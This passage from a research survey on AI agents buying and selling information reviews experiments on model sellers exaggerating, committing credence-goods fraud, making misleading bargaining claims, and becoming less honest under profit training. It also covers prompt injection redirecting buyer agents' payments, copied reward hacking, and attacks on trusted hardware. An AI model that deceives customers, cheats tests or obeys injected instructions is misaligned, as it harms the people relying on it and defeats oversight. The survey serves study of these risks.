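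| Seller's bias b | Most intervals possible | Information in the best equilibrium | Information the models conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but at every level of bias they revealed far more than the theory allows. They typically reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff or to be honest.

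In Sobel's terms these reports are lies, but they did not deceive the statistical buyer, which learned to subtract the bias. If a buyer had no records and took the reports at face value, it would choose exactly the cover the seller wanted. The seller therefore gains from exaggerating only when its customers are new.

The experiment also tested whether the models could have played the equilibrium. When the prompt revealed how many intervals there should be, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. Following the hint usually raised the seller's loss, because a buyer that has already learned to decode the seller's messages punishes vagueness. The models' usual frankness was therefore the better choice for the seller in this experiment, so it is poor evidence of how they would behave where vagueness would benefit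 the seller.

### Fraud in repeated markets

Fraud was common in an experiment on *credence goods*, which are services such as car repairs and medical treatment where the buyer cannot judge what is needed. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had four experts compete for four customers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing all eight. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the experts can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays out of the market receives 1.6.

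An expert can cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), by giving the expensive treatment for a small one (overtreatment), or by charging the higher price for the cheap treatment (overcharging). Erlei and Meub varied the rules and the sellers' instructions, and ran 600 one-shot markets plus 15 markets of 16 rounds for each repeated condition.

In one-shot markets without rules against fraud, sellers with no stated objective and sellers told to maximise their own payoff always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. But they asked for so much that no customer came. When the markets were repeated with self-interested sellers, prices fell over the first few rounds, and almost every customer bought from the fourth round on. Sellers still committed fraud, as the table shows for repeated markets in which they could choose any treatment and charge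 either price. The human figures come from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter with nearly the same design.

| Sellers | Undertreatment, anonymous sellers | Overcharging, anonymous sellers | Undertreatment, identifiable sellers | Overcharging, identifiable sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 79% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 62% | 87% | 100% |
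| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 4% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 7% | 3% | 7% |

Customers learned their payoffs after each round, so they could tell when a treatment had failed. Where sellers were identifiable, customers could have avoided those that had cheated them, but the AI customers rarely did. In markets with self-interested sellers, customers made $55 in total over the 16 rounds when sellers were identifiable, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous. They could have made $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated objective, customers made more with identifiable sellers ($184) than with anonymous ones ($103).

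The customers looked mostly at the price level and ignored the incentives those prices gave the seller. In some one-shot markets, the expert had to charge for the treatment it actually gave. Sellers with no stated objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They made a profit of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so a customer should have expected the cheap treatment every time. Buying was therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average, less than the 1.6 from staying away, yet every customer bought. Self-interested sellers charged about 5 and 9, which gave them a profit of 3 either way and no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Honest treatment at those prices was worth 3 on average to the customer, but nobody bought.

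An information buyer with this habit would choose the cheapest storm outlook without asking who else pays the seller. However, the experiment tested only GPT-5.1, and the prompt told it to play a participant and find a strategy. The roles were called "Player A" and "Player B", so the model may have treated fraud as a legitimate move in a game. Fraud fell sharply after a one-sentence change to the objective. This suggests that a seller's instructions, which the buyer normally can't see, matter a great deal.

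### Lies that did not pay

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied bargaining in which each side's private information is the worst price it would accept. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) bargained with copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides made an offer and wrote a message. The trials varied in whether both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other side's limit. Each model played 320 trials.

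GPT-5.2 was also the judge, and it scored honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 means outright lies, 1 means claims that are misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. On the credulity scale, 2 means a critical listener and 4 means one that trusts the other side completely. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average honesty score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model, and the uninformed side's average credulity score was between 2.2 and 2.7. For example, one Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller presented $1.95 as a fair price for rice that it would have sold for $1.29.

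In the experiment, uninformed buyers took 58% to 70% of the gain from trade and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68%, although in theory the informed side should capture most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agents opened with ambitious offers and that the informed agents then moved towards those offers. The informed agents' misleading claims were not convincing enough to make up for this.

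Sellers became less honest when trained for profit. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarded it only for its share of the gain. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and their honesty scores fell by as much as 0.72. With one of the methods, the average price rose above what the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. The sellers' offers became aggressive but their messages stayed bland, so a monitor that looked only for lies in the text could have missed the change.

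Deception was not part of the reward. A firm that trains its selling agent on revenue might therefore unintentionally make it more misleading. This evidence comes from one small model bargaining over groceries, and the experiment did not involve selling information.

### How easily sellers manipulate AI buyers

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the buyer's side in a simulated marketplace, where customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor and businesses' agents answered them. Some businesses' descriptions included manipulative text: fake credentials (such as a Michelin listing), invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, or instructions disguised as system commands (prompt injection).

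Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, though the strongest form of prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The tactics were also crude. An agent can discount a restaurant's claims about awards and still have no way to tell whether a storm warning is 80% or 60% accurate.

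All the models, including the resistant ones, strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. In an information market, this bias would favour sellers of random warnings, who can reply at once, over sellers who take time to make a forecast.

### Deception or poor play

Before calling a false message strategic, we would want to know that the seller had information that contradicted it, that the seller's messages change when its incentives do, and that the message earned more than an honest one would have. Some experiments make the first condition easy to establish. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), for example, each seller privately chooses both the quality it produces and the quality it advertises.

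By this standard, the untrained bargainers misled without much strategic skill. They knew the other side's limit and misrepresented their own, but still ended up with the smaller share. The sellers in the cheap-talk game matched their exaggeration to their bias, but exaggerating earned them nothing against that buyer. The GPT-5.1 experts come closer to strategic deception. They had a perfect diagnosis, their fraud nearly disappeared when their objective changed, and cheating was the most profitable choice once a customer had committed to buy. But in the one-shot markets, they set prices that left them with no customers to cheat. The trained Qwen seller is the clearest case of strategic deception, since it was less honest and earned more after training.

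Misleading behaviour may also spread by imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that in programming tasks, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and never copied the cheating.

A clumsy deceiver can cost the shipper as much as a skilled one. The difference still matters when designing a remedy, because most remedies rely on agents to recognise and follow their incentives. In the credence-goods experiment, theory predicts that sellers who must charge for the treatment they give will set prices that earn equal profit on both treatments, and will then treat honestly. When Erlei and Meub imposed this rule in repeated markets with anonymous sellers, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective undertreated every customer with a big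 problem. Market efficiency was 9%, against 47% without the rule. Among the 2011 human subjects, the same rule had raised efficiency from 13% to 34%.

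## Inspection before purchase

One answer to the inspection paradox is a buyer that can forget. Rahaman and colleagues tested such buyers in the Information Bazaar, a simulated marketplace from 2024. Their buying agents can forget because a language model, unlike a human reader, retains nothing of a text once its operator removes the text from the model's input.

### How the Information Bazaar works

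A purchase in the Bazaar has five steps:

1. A principal gives its buying agent a question and a budget. The agent posts a *tender*, which states the question and the most it may spend, on a bulletin board.
2. Selling agents search their own documents and reply with a limited number of *quotes*. Each quote contains the full text of a passage, its price and a score for how closely it matches the question.
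3. The buying agent discards duplicates, keeps the 50 best-scoring quotes and runs a reranker, a small program that compares each passage with the question. A language model then reads the top three and decides whether to buy each one.
4. The sellers of the chosen passages receive their prices, and the buying agent's memory of the other passages is wiped.
5. The agent drafts an answer from what it bought. It may post follow-up questions as new tenders until it runs out of budget or reaches a limit on their number.

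The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models. Llama 2 generated questions that particular passages could answer. Filtering and a final selection by hand left 110 questions. Each came from a known passage (the "gold passage"), so the experimenters knew which passage a good buyer should choose.

### What inspection improved

One experiment offered buyers three passages for each of 30 questions: the gold passage and two others on the same topic. The other two cost 10 credits each, and the gold passage's price varied from 0 to 80. Some buyers could read the passages before buying, while others saw only the paper and section titles. The table shows how being able to read the passages changed what buyers bought.

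| Buyer | Only the gold passage | Gold passage and others | Only others | Nothing | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | +18.3 | −13.1 | −6.7 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4 | +17.2 | +1.4 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.8 | +3.8 | −3.5 | −6.7 | −1.5 |

Rahaman and colleagues label these changes only "Δ%", which probably means percentage points. If so, each row should sum to zero, because the four outcomes cover everything a buyer could do. Not every row does, so the figures are approximate. GPT-4 bought the gold passage much more often when it could read passages before buying, whereas Llama 2 mainly switched from buying it with other passages to buying it alone. Llama 2's total purchases of the gold passage, the sum of the first two columns, rose by only about 5 points.

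A second experiment compared the answers that Llama 2 buyers wrote after spending the same amount with and without inspection. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the answers of buyers that could inspect, especially at higher spending. Without inspection, quality stopped improving at about 50 credits. However, the buyers without inspection also lacked the reranker, so some of the gain may come from better search rather than the language model's judgement.

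Buyers still made some irrational choices after reading the passages. When the experimenters offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-3.5 often bought both. It improved when prompted to simulate an argument between a colleague who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money. The order of the passages also influenced all three models. These models are several generations old, and current ones would probably read and compare better.

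Rahaman and colleagues also prove that inspection cannot lower a buyer's expected payoff, assuming that reading a passage never makes it less attractive than its title did. That assumption excludes the main reason to inspect, which is to find out whether a passage with a promising title is useless. It also conflicts with their experiment, in which inspection made buyers less likely to choose only the other passages.

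The more serious limitation is that no seller in the Bazaar tried to mislead buyers, for example by inventing a finding or cutting a passage short to hide a caveat. The sellers offered genuine passages at prices the simulation derived from the first author's citation count, and they could not adjust those prices to demand. So although the experiments show that a language model can judge whether a text is relevant to a question, they do not test whether it can detect that the text is misleading.

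### An inspecting buyer pays for surprises

If the shipper's agent in the storm market can read tonight's outlook before deciding whether to buy it, the seller gets paid only for warnings. Without a warning, the agent will sail unhedged, as it would have done anyway, so the outlook is worth nothing. With a warning, the agent hedges for 30 instead of facing an expected loss of 50, so the outlook is worth 20. Warnings occur on 32% of voyages, so the outlook is worth an average of 0.32 × 20 = 6.4 per voyage, the same amount the agent would have been willing to pay for it unseen.

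An honest seller can therefore earn the same average income with or without inspection, but with inspection all of it comes from storm warnings. A seller that always warns of a storm could charge a trusting agent 20 on every voyage. The shipper would then pay 50 per voyage including the hedge, compared with 20 if it bought no signal. Inspection doesn't protect the agent, because "storm likely" reads the same whether or not the seller made a forecast.

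Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, define the quantity that an inspecting buyer pays for. If x₀ is the action the buyer would take without the text i, and U is its payoff, the value of the text after reading is

V(i) = maxₓ E[U(x) | i] − E[U(x₀) | i]

minus the price. Both terms use the buyer's beliefs after reading. If the text is one-sided, these beliefs are wrong, and so is the buyer's estimate of what the text is worth.

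### The missing context

In the central example, a buyer thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. The seller knows a true claim that would raise this estimate to 0.4, and some true context that would then lower it to 0.2. The seller can deliver the claim with or without the context.

The table gives the value of each for two buyers. One is a forecaster paid by a logarithmic score, which rewards putting a high probability on what happens. The other is a shipper on a route where the probability of storms is 0.1, the usual hedge costs 30, and the possible loss is 100. "Apparent value" is what the buyer would pay after reading, and "actual value" is the expected benefit given everything the seller knows.

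| What the seller delivers | Buyer's belief | Apparent value, forecaster | Actual value, forecaster | Apparent value, shipper | Actual value, shipper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 0.4 | 0.311 | −0.047 | 10 | −10 |
| Claim with context | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |

The forecaster would pay seven times as much for the claim alone as for the claim with its context, even though the claim alone would leave it worse off than no information. The shipper would pay up to 10 for the claim alone and then spend 30 on a hedge against an expected loss of 20. With the context, it would sail unhedged and pay the seller nothing. The seller therefore earns more by leaving the context out, however carefully the buyer reads.

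As in the earlier ten-buoy example, a buyer that knew the seller had some context would interpret silence as bad news. With the probabilities that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh chose, favourable context would have raised the probability from 0.4 to 0.5, so only a seller with unfavourable context would stay silent, and the buyer should lower its estimate to 0.2. Silence is a danger to buyers that do not know the context exists.

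### Recursive inspection

The proposed remedy is to let other sellers supply the missing context. When a claim would cost the shipper money, other sellers can profit by refuting it. Suppose the claim is priced at 10, and the shipper is about to spend 40 on the claim and the hedge together when it could sail unhedged at an expected cost of 20. A rival that knows about the calm buoys could therefore charge up to 20 for pointing them out.

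The *recursive inspection protocol* organises these purchases as follows:

1. The buyer posts its decision, such as whether to insure a cargo, and sellers reply with priced texts.
2. Before buying anything, the buyer's agent posts a second question: which of these texts are worth buying? Sellers reply with texts that bear on that choice.
3. The agent repeats this to a depth fixed in advance.
4. It then makes its purchases in reverse order, starting with the last round of offers. At each stage it can read the offers from that round and all earlier ones, along with everything it has already bought from later rounds. It forgets the later offers that it declined.
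5. It makes the original decision using everything it bought.

A simpler version would run the Bazaar on itself, with each purchase informing only the choice directly before it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show why this fails, using the example of an agent choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are best, rice is slightly worse, and raw legumes are toxic. The first round offers two facts, "legumes are toxic" and "rice is unhealthy". The second round offers a third, "boiling removes the toxins". In the simpler version, the agent can use the fact about boiling to decide which of the first two facts to buy, but it no longer has that fact when it chooses the meal. The best it can do is learn that legumes are toxic and eat rice. In the recursive protocol, the agent keeps the fact about boiling and eats the boiled legumes.

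They also prove that the recursive protocol is at least as good, on average, as any other rule that cannot use information from later offers without buying it. The average is taken before the buyer knows what it will be offered. The buyer's purchases can still fall short of the best possible set, because with hindsight it would always have been cheaper to skip the texts that only helped it decide what to buy.

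The theorem compares rules for the buyer and takes the sellers' offers as given. It does not show that sellers will offer honest texts, or that any of them has the missing context and finds it worth selling. It also does not consider that a different buying rule might attract better offers. Finally, it assumes a buyer that reasons perfectly from correct probabilities. Such a buyer already knows how often a seller's "storm likely" is right, which the buyer in the storm market has trouble finding out.

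Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a working server on which bots answer the second-round questions, but they report no experiment testing whether it improves buyers' decisions. The cost of extra rounds is also hard to justify when the average x402 payment is 5.5 cents, because each round requires new offers and more reading by a language model.

### Paying AI models for what they add

The recursive protocol suits sellers that already have their information. When an AI model has to use resources to generate it, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different rule, intended for training. The rule addresses *scalable oversight*, the problem of judging the work of AI models that know more than their evaluators. An evaluator who rewards whatever seems most useful is in the same position as the inspecting buyer and can end up training a model to leave out context.

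In their *marginal-value mechanism*, copies of one model take turns. Each copy either adds information or passes, and the evaluator notes what it would do after each contribution. When nobody has anything to add, the evaluator uses all the information to estimate how much each contribution improved the decision. If xₙ is the action the evaluator would choose after the first n contributions, the reward for contribution n is

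Rₙ = E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | everything contributed] − cost of contribution n

In the forecasting example, suppose the first copy states only the claim, the second adds the context, and the final probability is 0.2. Ignoring costs, the first copy receives −0.047 because it moved the evaluator from 0.1 to 0.4, further from the final probability, and the second receives 0.092 for correcting the error. If the first copy had stated both the claim and the context, it would have received 0.044 and left the second nothing to correct, so the first copy now does better by being honest and complete.

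In the proposed equilibrium, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others pass. The number of copies has to be open-ended because a fixed group could collude to share a larger total reward. Collusion is unsafe if another copy can always join and profit from exposing the group.

The mechanism's inventors point out a flaw in it. For example, an evaluator must choose between two actions, the right one worth 1 and the wrong one worth 0, and it initially favours the wrong one. A cheap fact would change its mind, but a second cheap fact appears to refute the first, and rebutting that refutation costs 100. No copy will spend 100 to gain 1, so the refutation would stand. The copy that stated the first fact would receive −1, and the copy that misled the evaluator with the second would receive 1. A copy that anticipates this won't state the first fact, so the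 evaluator chooses the wrong action.

If the decision were worth more than 100, producing the rebuttal would justify its cost. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore hope to prove that the evaluator's loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the correct information, but have not yet done so. A small forecaster with an unusual but correct storm warning could face the same problem in a market if a rival can cast doubt on the warning for a cent and only an expensive survey flight would show who is right.

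### Does the buyer really forget?

All of these schemes need a buyer that forgets any information it declines to buy. In the Bazaar, the simulation guaranteed this because it controlled the buying agents. In a real market, the shipper controls its own agent. It can save a copy of every quote before the agent reads it, so it still has the quote even though the language model keeps nothing between calls.

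*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) analyzes what changes if a player can make a binding commitment to forget, represented as a pill that other players can see being taken. In its version of the inspection paradox, a spy wants to sell a list of names. The buyer pays into escrow, checks the list, and can get the money back by taking the pill. The buyer can also demand that the spy take the pill after a sale, so that the spy can't sell the list again. The commitment has to be credible, and the paper notes that a computer program could keep hidden copies unless some technology prevents it.

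Deleting the text after inspection may not be enough to protect the seller. "Storm likely" contains only one yes-or-no fact, so a single visible choice by the buyer's agent can reveal all of it. For example, a shipper could instruct its agent to decline immediately if the forecast warns of a storm and to wait a minute before declining if it does not. The seller therefore needs a guarantee about everything that leaves the inspection, including the timing of the agent's response. Longer texts, such as datasets, are easier to protect because one such choice would reveal very little of their content.

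### Trusted hardware

The leading technical proposal is the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a processor feature that isolates a running program and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The processor can sign an *attestation*, a statement of which program is running. A seller could check the attestation before sending its text to confirm that the program will delete the text if no sale follows.

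*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a sale for inventors and investors. Each side sends an agent into the TEE, and the buyer's agent carries a spending limit. The seller's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. Otherwise it deletes the session.

In the model, the seller could earn a fraction α of the invention's value without the buyer, and the two sides split the remaining gain equally, so the price is (1 + α)/2 times the value. If a forecast is worth 6.4 to the shipper and the seller could earn 1.6 from it without the shipper, it would sell for 4. Without the TEE, the seller would reveal nothing. The spending limit also protects the buyer if its agent misjudges how much to pay.

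The model solves the problem of theft but assumes that revealing the invention shows the buyer's agent what it is worth. That may be roughly true of a clock design, which the agent can analyse, but it isn't true of a storm warning. Even in theory, the guarantee against theft is limited, because those who run the hardware could break in and steal the secret. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several providers, but very valuable secrets could still be worth stealing.

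Real hardware has proved much weaker than the model assumes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts the same data at the same address the same way every time, so an attacker can recognise repeated values. This allowed them to extract from a fully updated Intel server the key that authenticates attestations. With the key, they could make an unprotected program appear to be running inside a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

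A dishonest buyer is especially well placed to carry out this attack. A shipper that runs the inspection on its own server has the physical access the attack requires, and could record every quote while appearing to prove to sellers that it forgets them. At 5.5 cents per purchase, a $1,000 device would pay for itself after about 18,000 stolen texts. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent, and Intel has indicated that a software update cannot fix the encryption.

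*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) considers a hardware fix unrealistic for now and proposes certifying who keeps the machine. A cloud provider or bank signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the seller checks that the attestation comes from a certified processor. This adds about 5 milliseconds to the check. The scheme defeats a shipper with a machine in its own office, as long as nobody can tamper with the machines in the certified data centre.

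The seller then has to trust the data centre's operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at a company that builds on this technology, reaches the same conclusion about Google, Microsoft and Amazon. For example, an attestation from one of Google's standard confidential machines does not show that the machine is in a Google data centre. The review also warns that a government could legally compel an operator to give it access and keep this secret. Attackers do not always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret behind the attestations of one generation of AMD server chips.

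It is probably reasonable for a seller to trust a large cloud provider to delete a storm outlook worth a few cents. The seller of a valuable trade secret faces a greater risk that an insider or a court order will expose it.

### Whether selling agents believe the guarantee

A guarantee of deletion helps only if sellers respond by revealing more. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models as agents for inventors. In each of 2,000 runs, a buyer's agent asked about an invention, and another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

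The average score was 0.30 with no TEE and 0.45 when the prompt merely stated that the conversation took place in a TEE. It was 0.47 after a successful attestation and 0.09 after a failed one.

A successful attestation had a small average effect, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more after seeing one (0.64, up from 0.24), GPT-5.2 hardly changed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed about 70% less. All ten models became more guarded after a failed attestation. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can recognise danger but cannot reliably recognise safety.

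The effect of the bare statement is also worrying, because a dishonest buyer could make the same statement without having a TEE. The experiment used no real TEE, and a simulated tool simply returned "true" or "false" as the attestation. The results therefore show how the agents react to evidence, but not whether they could tell a genuine attestation from a forged one.

### Revealing only part of the information

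If a seller shows the buyer only part of the information, the buyer does not need to forget what it saw. The simplest way to do this is a free preview, but the seller chooses what goes into it. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) points out that free information changes the buyer's beliefs, and therefore how much it values the rest. For example, a perfectly accurate storm warning is worth 14 to a shipper that puts the probability of a storm at 0.2, but 21 to one that puts it at 0.3. A seller could therefore raise its price by previewing an alarming buoy reading. If it always previewed the same buoy, calm readings would lower the price on other days, and in this example the average price would be no higher than 14. The seller gains only if it chooses the preview after seeing the readings.

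*Zero-knowledge proofs*, a stricter form of partial disclosure, are cryptographic procedures that let a seller convince a buyer that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They work for well-defined mathematical problems. For example, a seller can prove that it has a solution to a puzzle without showing the solution. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that extending these proofs to informal claims is still a research problem.

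Even a perfect proof covers only the statement that the buyer asked about. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item on sale can lift 10,000 pounds using little petrol. The item is an elephant, and the buyer did not think to ask how much water it drinks. More questions would help, but each proof takes a lot of computation, and the answers gradually reveal what the seller wants to protect. Even one answer can reveal too much, since a competitor can benefit from learning that a problem has a solution. Stephenson and colleagues argue for using a TEE instead, because an agent that can read the entire text is better able to notice problems the buyer did not think to ask about.

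Trusted hardware can also be used to certify how information was produced. *PAL*M* (2026) uses it to attest properties of large generative models, but excludes physical attacks like the one by Chuang and colleagues. With an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof, a storm seller could show that a particular program produced its warning from particular buoy readings. This would expose a seller who uses no weather data, provided that the buoys sign their readings. It would not show that the program is right 80% of the time, and a seller with ten buoys could still supply a valid proof based only on the three with alarming readings.

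## Payment by outcome

A shipper may be unable to tell from the text whether "storm likely" is an honest warning, but it can wait until its ship arrives and then pay the seller according to the weather. The seller has to state a probability for this to work, because if the shipper paid only for correct forecasts, an honest seller would go unpaid for every false alarm.

Some payment formulas reward sellers for reporting uncertain beliefs as certainties. Suppose the shipper pays r if a storm follows a report of r, and 1 − r if the weather stays calm. When an honest seller's forecast indicates calm, the seller believes that a storm has probability 0.059. It expects to receive 0.059r + 0.941(1 − r), which falls as r rises, so it reports 0. A seller that believes the probability is 0.6 would report 1.

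### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* S(r, x) sets the payment from the report r and the outcome x, where x is 1 for a storm and 0 for calm. It is *proper* if a forecaster maximises its expected payment by reporting its true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report earns less. Meteorologists developed such rules in the 1950s, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, recount. The two best-known ones are:

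- the quadratic rule, or Brier score: S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)²
- the logarithmic rule: S(r, x) = ln r after a storm and ln(1 − r) after calm

The proof for the quadratic rule takes one line of algebra, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out for a contest between AI forecasters. If the seller believes q and reports r, its expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

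The report does not affect the last term, and (r − q)² is zero only when r = q. Reporting any other r therefore lowers the expected score by (r − q)². Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r) is also highest at r = q, the only point where its slope, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero. The two rules penalize extreme reports differently. A seller that reports a probability of 0 just before a storm loses 1 under the quadratic rule and an infinite amount under the logarithmic rule.

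The table shows the quadratic score for a seller that believes 0.059.

| Report | Score after a storm | Score after calm | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.941 |
| 0.059 | 0.114 | 0.997 | 0.945 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.925 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.886 |

A proper scoring rule rewards a seller for reporting its belief honestly, but the belief may be poor. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), finds that forecasters built on language models are often badly calibrated, so their stated probabilities do not match how often the events occur. An overconfident seller will honestly report the wrong probability and lose money for it. This is an advantage over penalties for lying, which require the buyer to establish what the seller believed.

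The rule also has to make forecasting worth the effort. A seller that skips the work can report the usual 0.2, with an expected squared error of 0.16, while forecasting and reporting honestly lowers the expected error to 0.118. If the shipper pays a times the quadratic score, forecasting raises the seller's expected payment by 0.042a. Forecasting costs the seller 3, so a must be at least about 71 to cover it.

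### When the seller also earns a commission

Suppose the insurer again pays the seller 5 for every hedge. When the forecast indicates calm, an honest report of 0.059 leaves the cargo unhedged. A report of 0.3 (strictly, slightly more) triggers the hedge and earns the seller the commission. This lie raises the report by 0.241, which costs the seller 0.241²a, or about 0.058a. The seller therefore profits from lying unless a is at least 86.

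The forecast is worth only 6.4 to the shipper, but at a = 86 an honest seller would receive about 76 per voyage. The shipper can subtract a fixed fee from the payment without changing which report is best for the seller. But if the fee brings the average payment down to 3, the seller owes the shipper 63 whenever a storm follows an honest report of 0.059. This happens on 4% of voyages, through no fault of the seller.

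A scale of 86 deters only sellers that have made the forecast. A seller that skips the forecast and reports 0.3 on every voyage saves 3 and collects 3.4 more in commission, while its expected squared error rises only from 0.118 to 0.170. A scale of about 122 would deter that seller too.

The logarithmic rule doesn't reduce an honest seller's loss when a storm follows its report of 0.059. At a scale of 27, which deters the original lie, the seller loses 77, compared with 76 under the quadratic rule at a scale of 86.

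No finite scale deters every lie, because a small lie that crosses the threshold wins the full benefit but incurs only a tiny penalty. A seller that believes 0.29 needs to move its report by only 0.01, which costs it 0.0001a, so a would have to be 50,000 to deter the lie. More generally, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that a lie of size d that wins a benefit b by crossing a threshold is profitable whenever b exceeds ad².

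### Charging the seller for the decision it causes

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, solves this problem for a buyer that knows the seller's side interest. In Boutilier's example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback if the mayor rents the hall. The mayor should pay

proper score − forecaster's side benefit from the decision that followed

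The kickback and the deduction cancel, so the forecaster's total income equals the score. Boutilier proves that every proper payment rule for such a forecaster has this form. In the storm market, the shipper would deduct 5 whenever it hedges. Honesty is then the seller's best policy for any positive a, but getting the seller to do the work still takes a scale of 71.

The shipper does not have to reveal its threshold of 0.3 in advance. It can promise to deduct the side benefit of whatever decision it makes, as long as the seller can verify the decision afterwards.

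The size of the benefit is hard to know. Boutilier shows that if the shipper knows each possible benefit only to within δ, the seller can gain up to 2δ by lying, or up to δ if the shipper always uses, say, the midpoint of its range. Suppose the shipper deducts 5 and the true commission is 6. The remaining 1 makes it profitable for the seller to report 0.3 when the true probability is 0.059, unless a is at least 17. Smaller lies close to the threshold are profitable even then. They do less harm, because a shipper that hedges at a true probability of 0.29 spends 30 to avoid an expected loss of 29.

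Boutilier therefore suggests concentrating the penalties near the thresholds where a wrong decision is expensive. One way to do this in the storm market is to charge the seller a share of the shipper's costs, which are 30 for each hedge and 100 for each storm that hits an unhedged cargo. A 39% share is enough to deter a seller on the full commission of 5 from lying or shirking. The seller then loses 39 from an unforeseen storm, compared with 108 under a quadratic score scaled by 122. But the seller has no reason to be accurate beyond putting its report on the correct side of 0.3.

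A seller may also refuse to take part, since it does better by staying silent if it expects the buyer to make the decision the seller prefers anyway. To prevent this whatever the seller expects, the shipper would have to guarantee the seller at least 5 per voyage, for example by paying 5 whenever the shipper does not hedge. That would cost 3.4 on average. The guarantee is unnecessary in the storm market, because an uninformed shipper sails unhedged and a silent seller earns no commission.

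Boutilier's rule suits interests that the seller discloses, such as a published referral fee. It doesn't help the shipper discover secret ones, and a seller has an incentive to hide its commission if it knows the shipper will deduct it.

### Agents that compete to be chosen

Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to a platform where several language-model agents offer contributions, such as search results. Each agent reports how confident it is that its contribution is relevant, and the platform uses the contributions from the most confident agents. The side benefit comes from being chosen, and the platform controls that benefit, so it can calculate how much to deduct.

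Their *audited pivot scoring* pays each agent

T = −G − P + (z/ε)[vy + ηS(r, y)]

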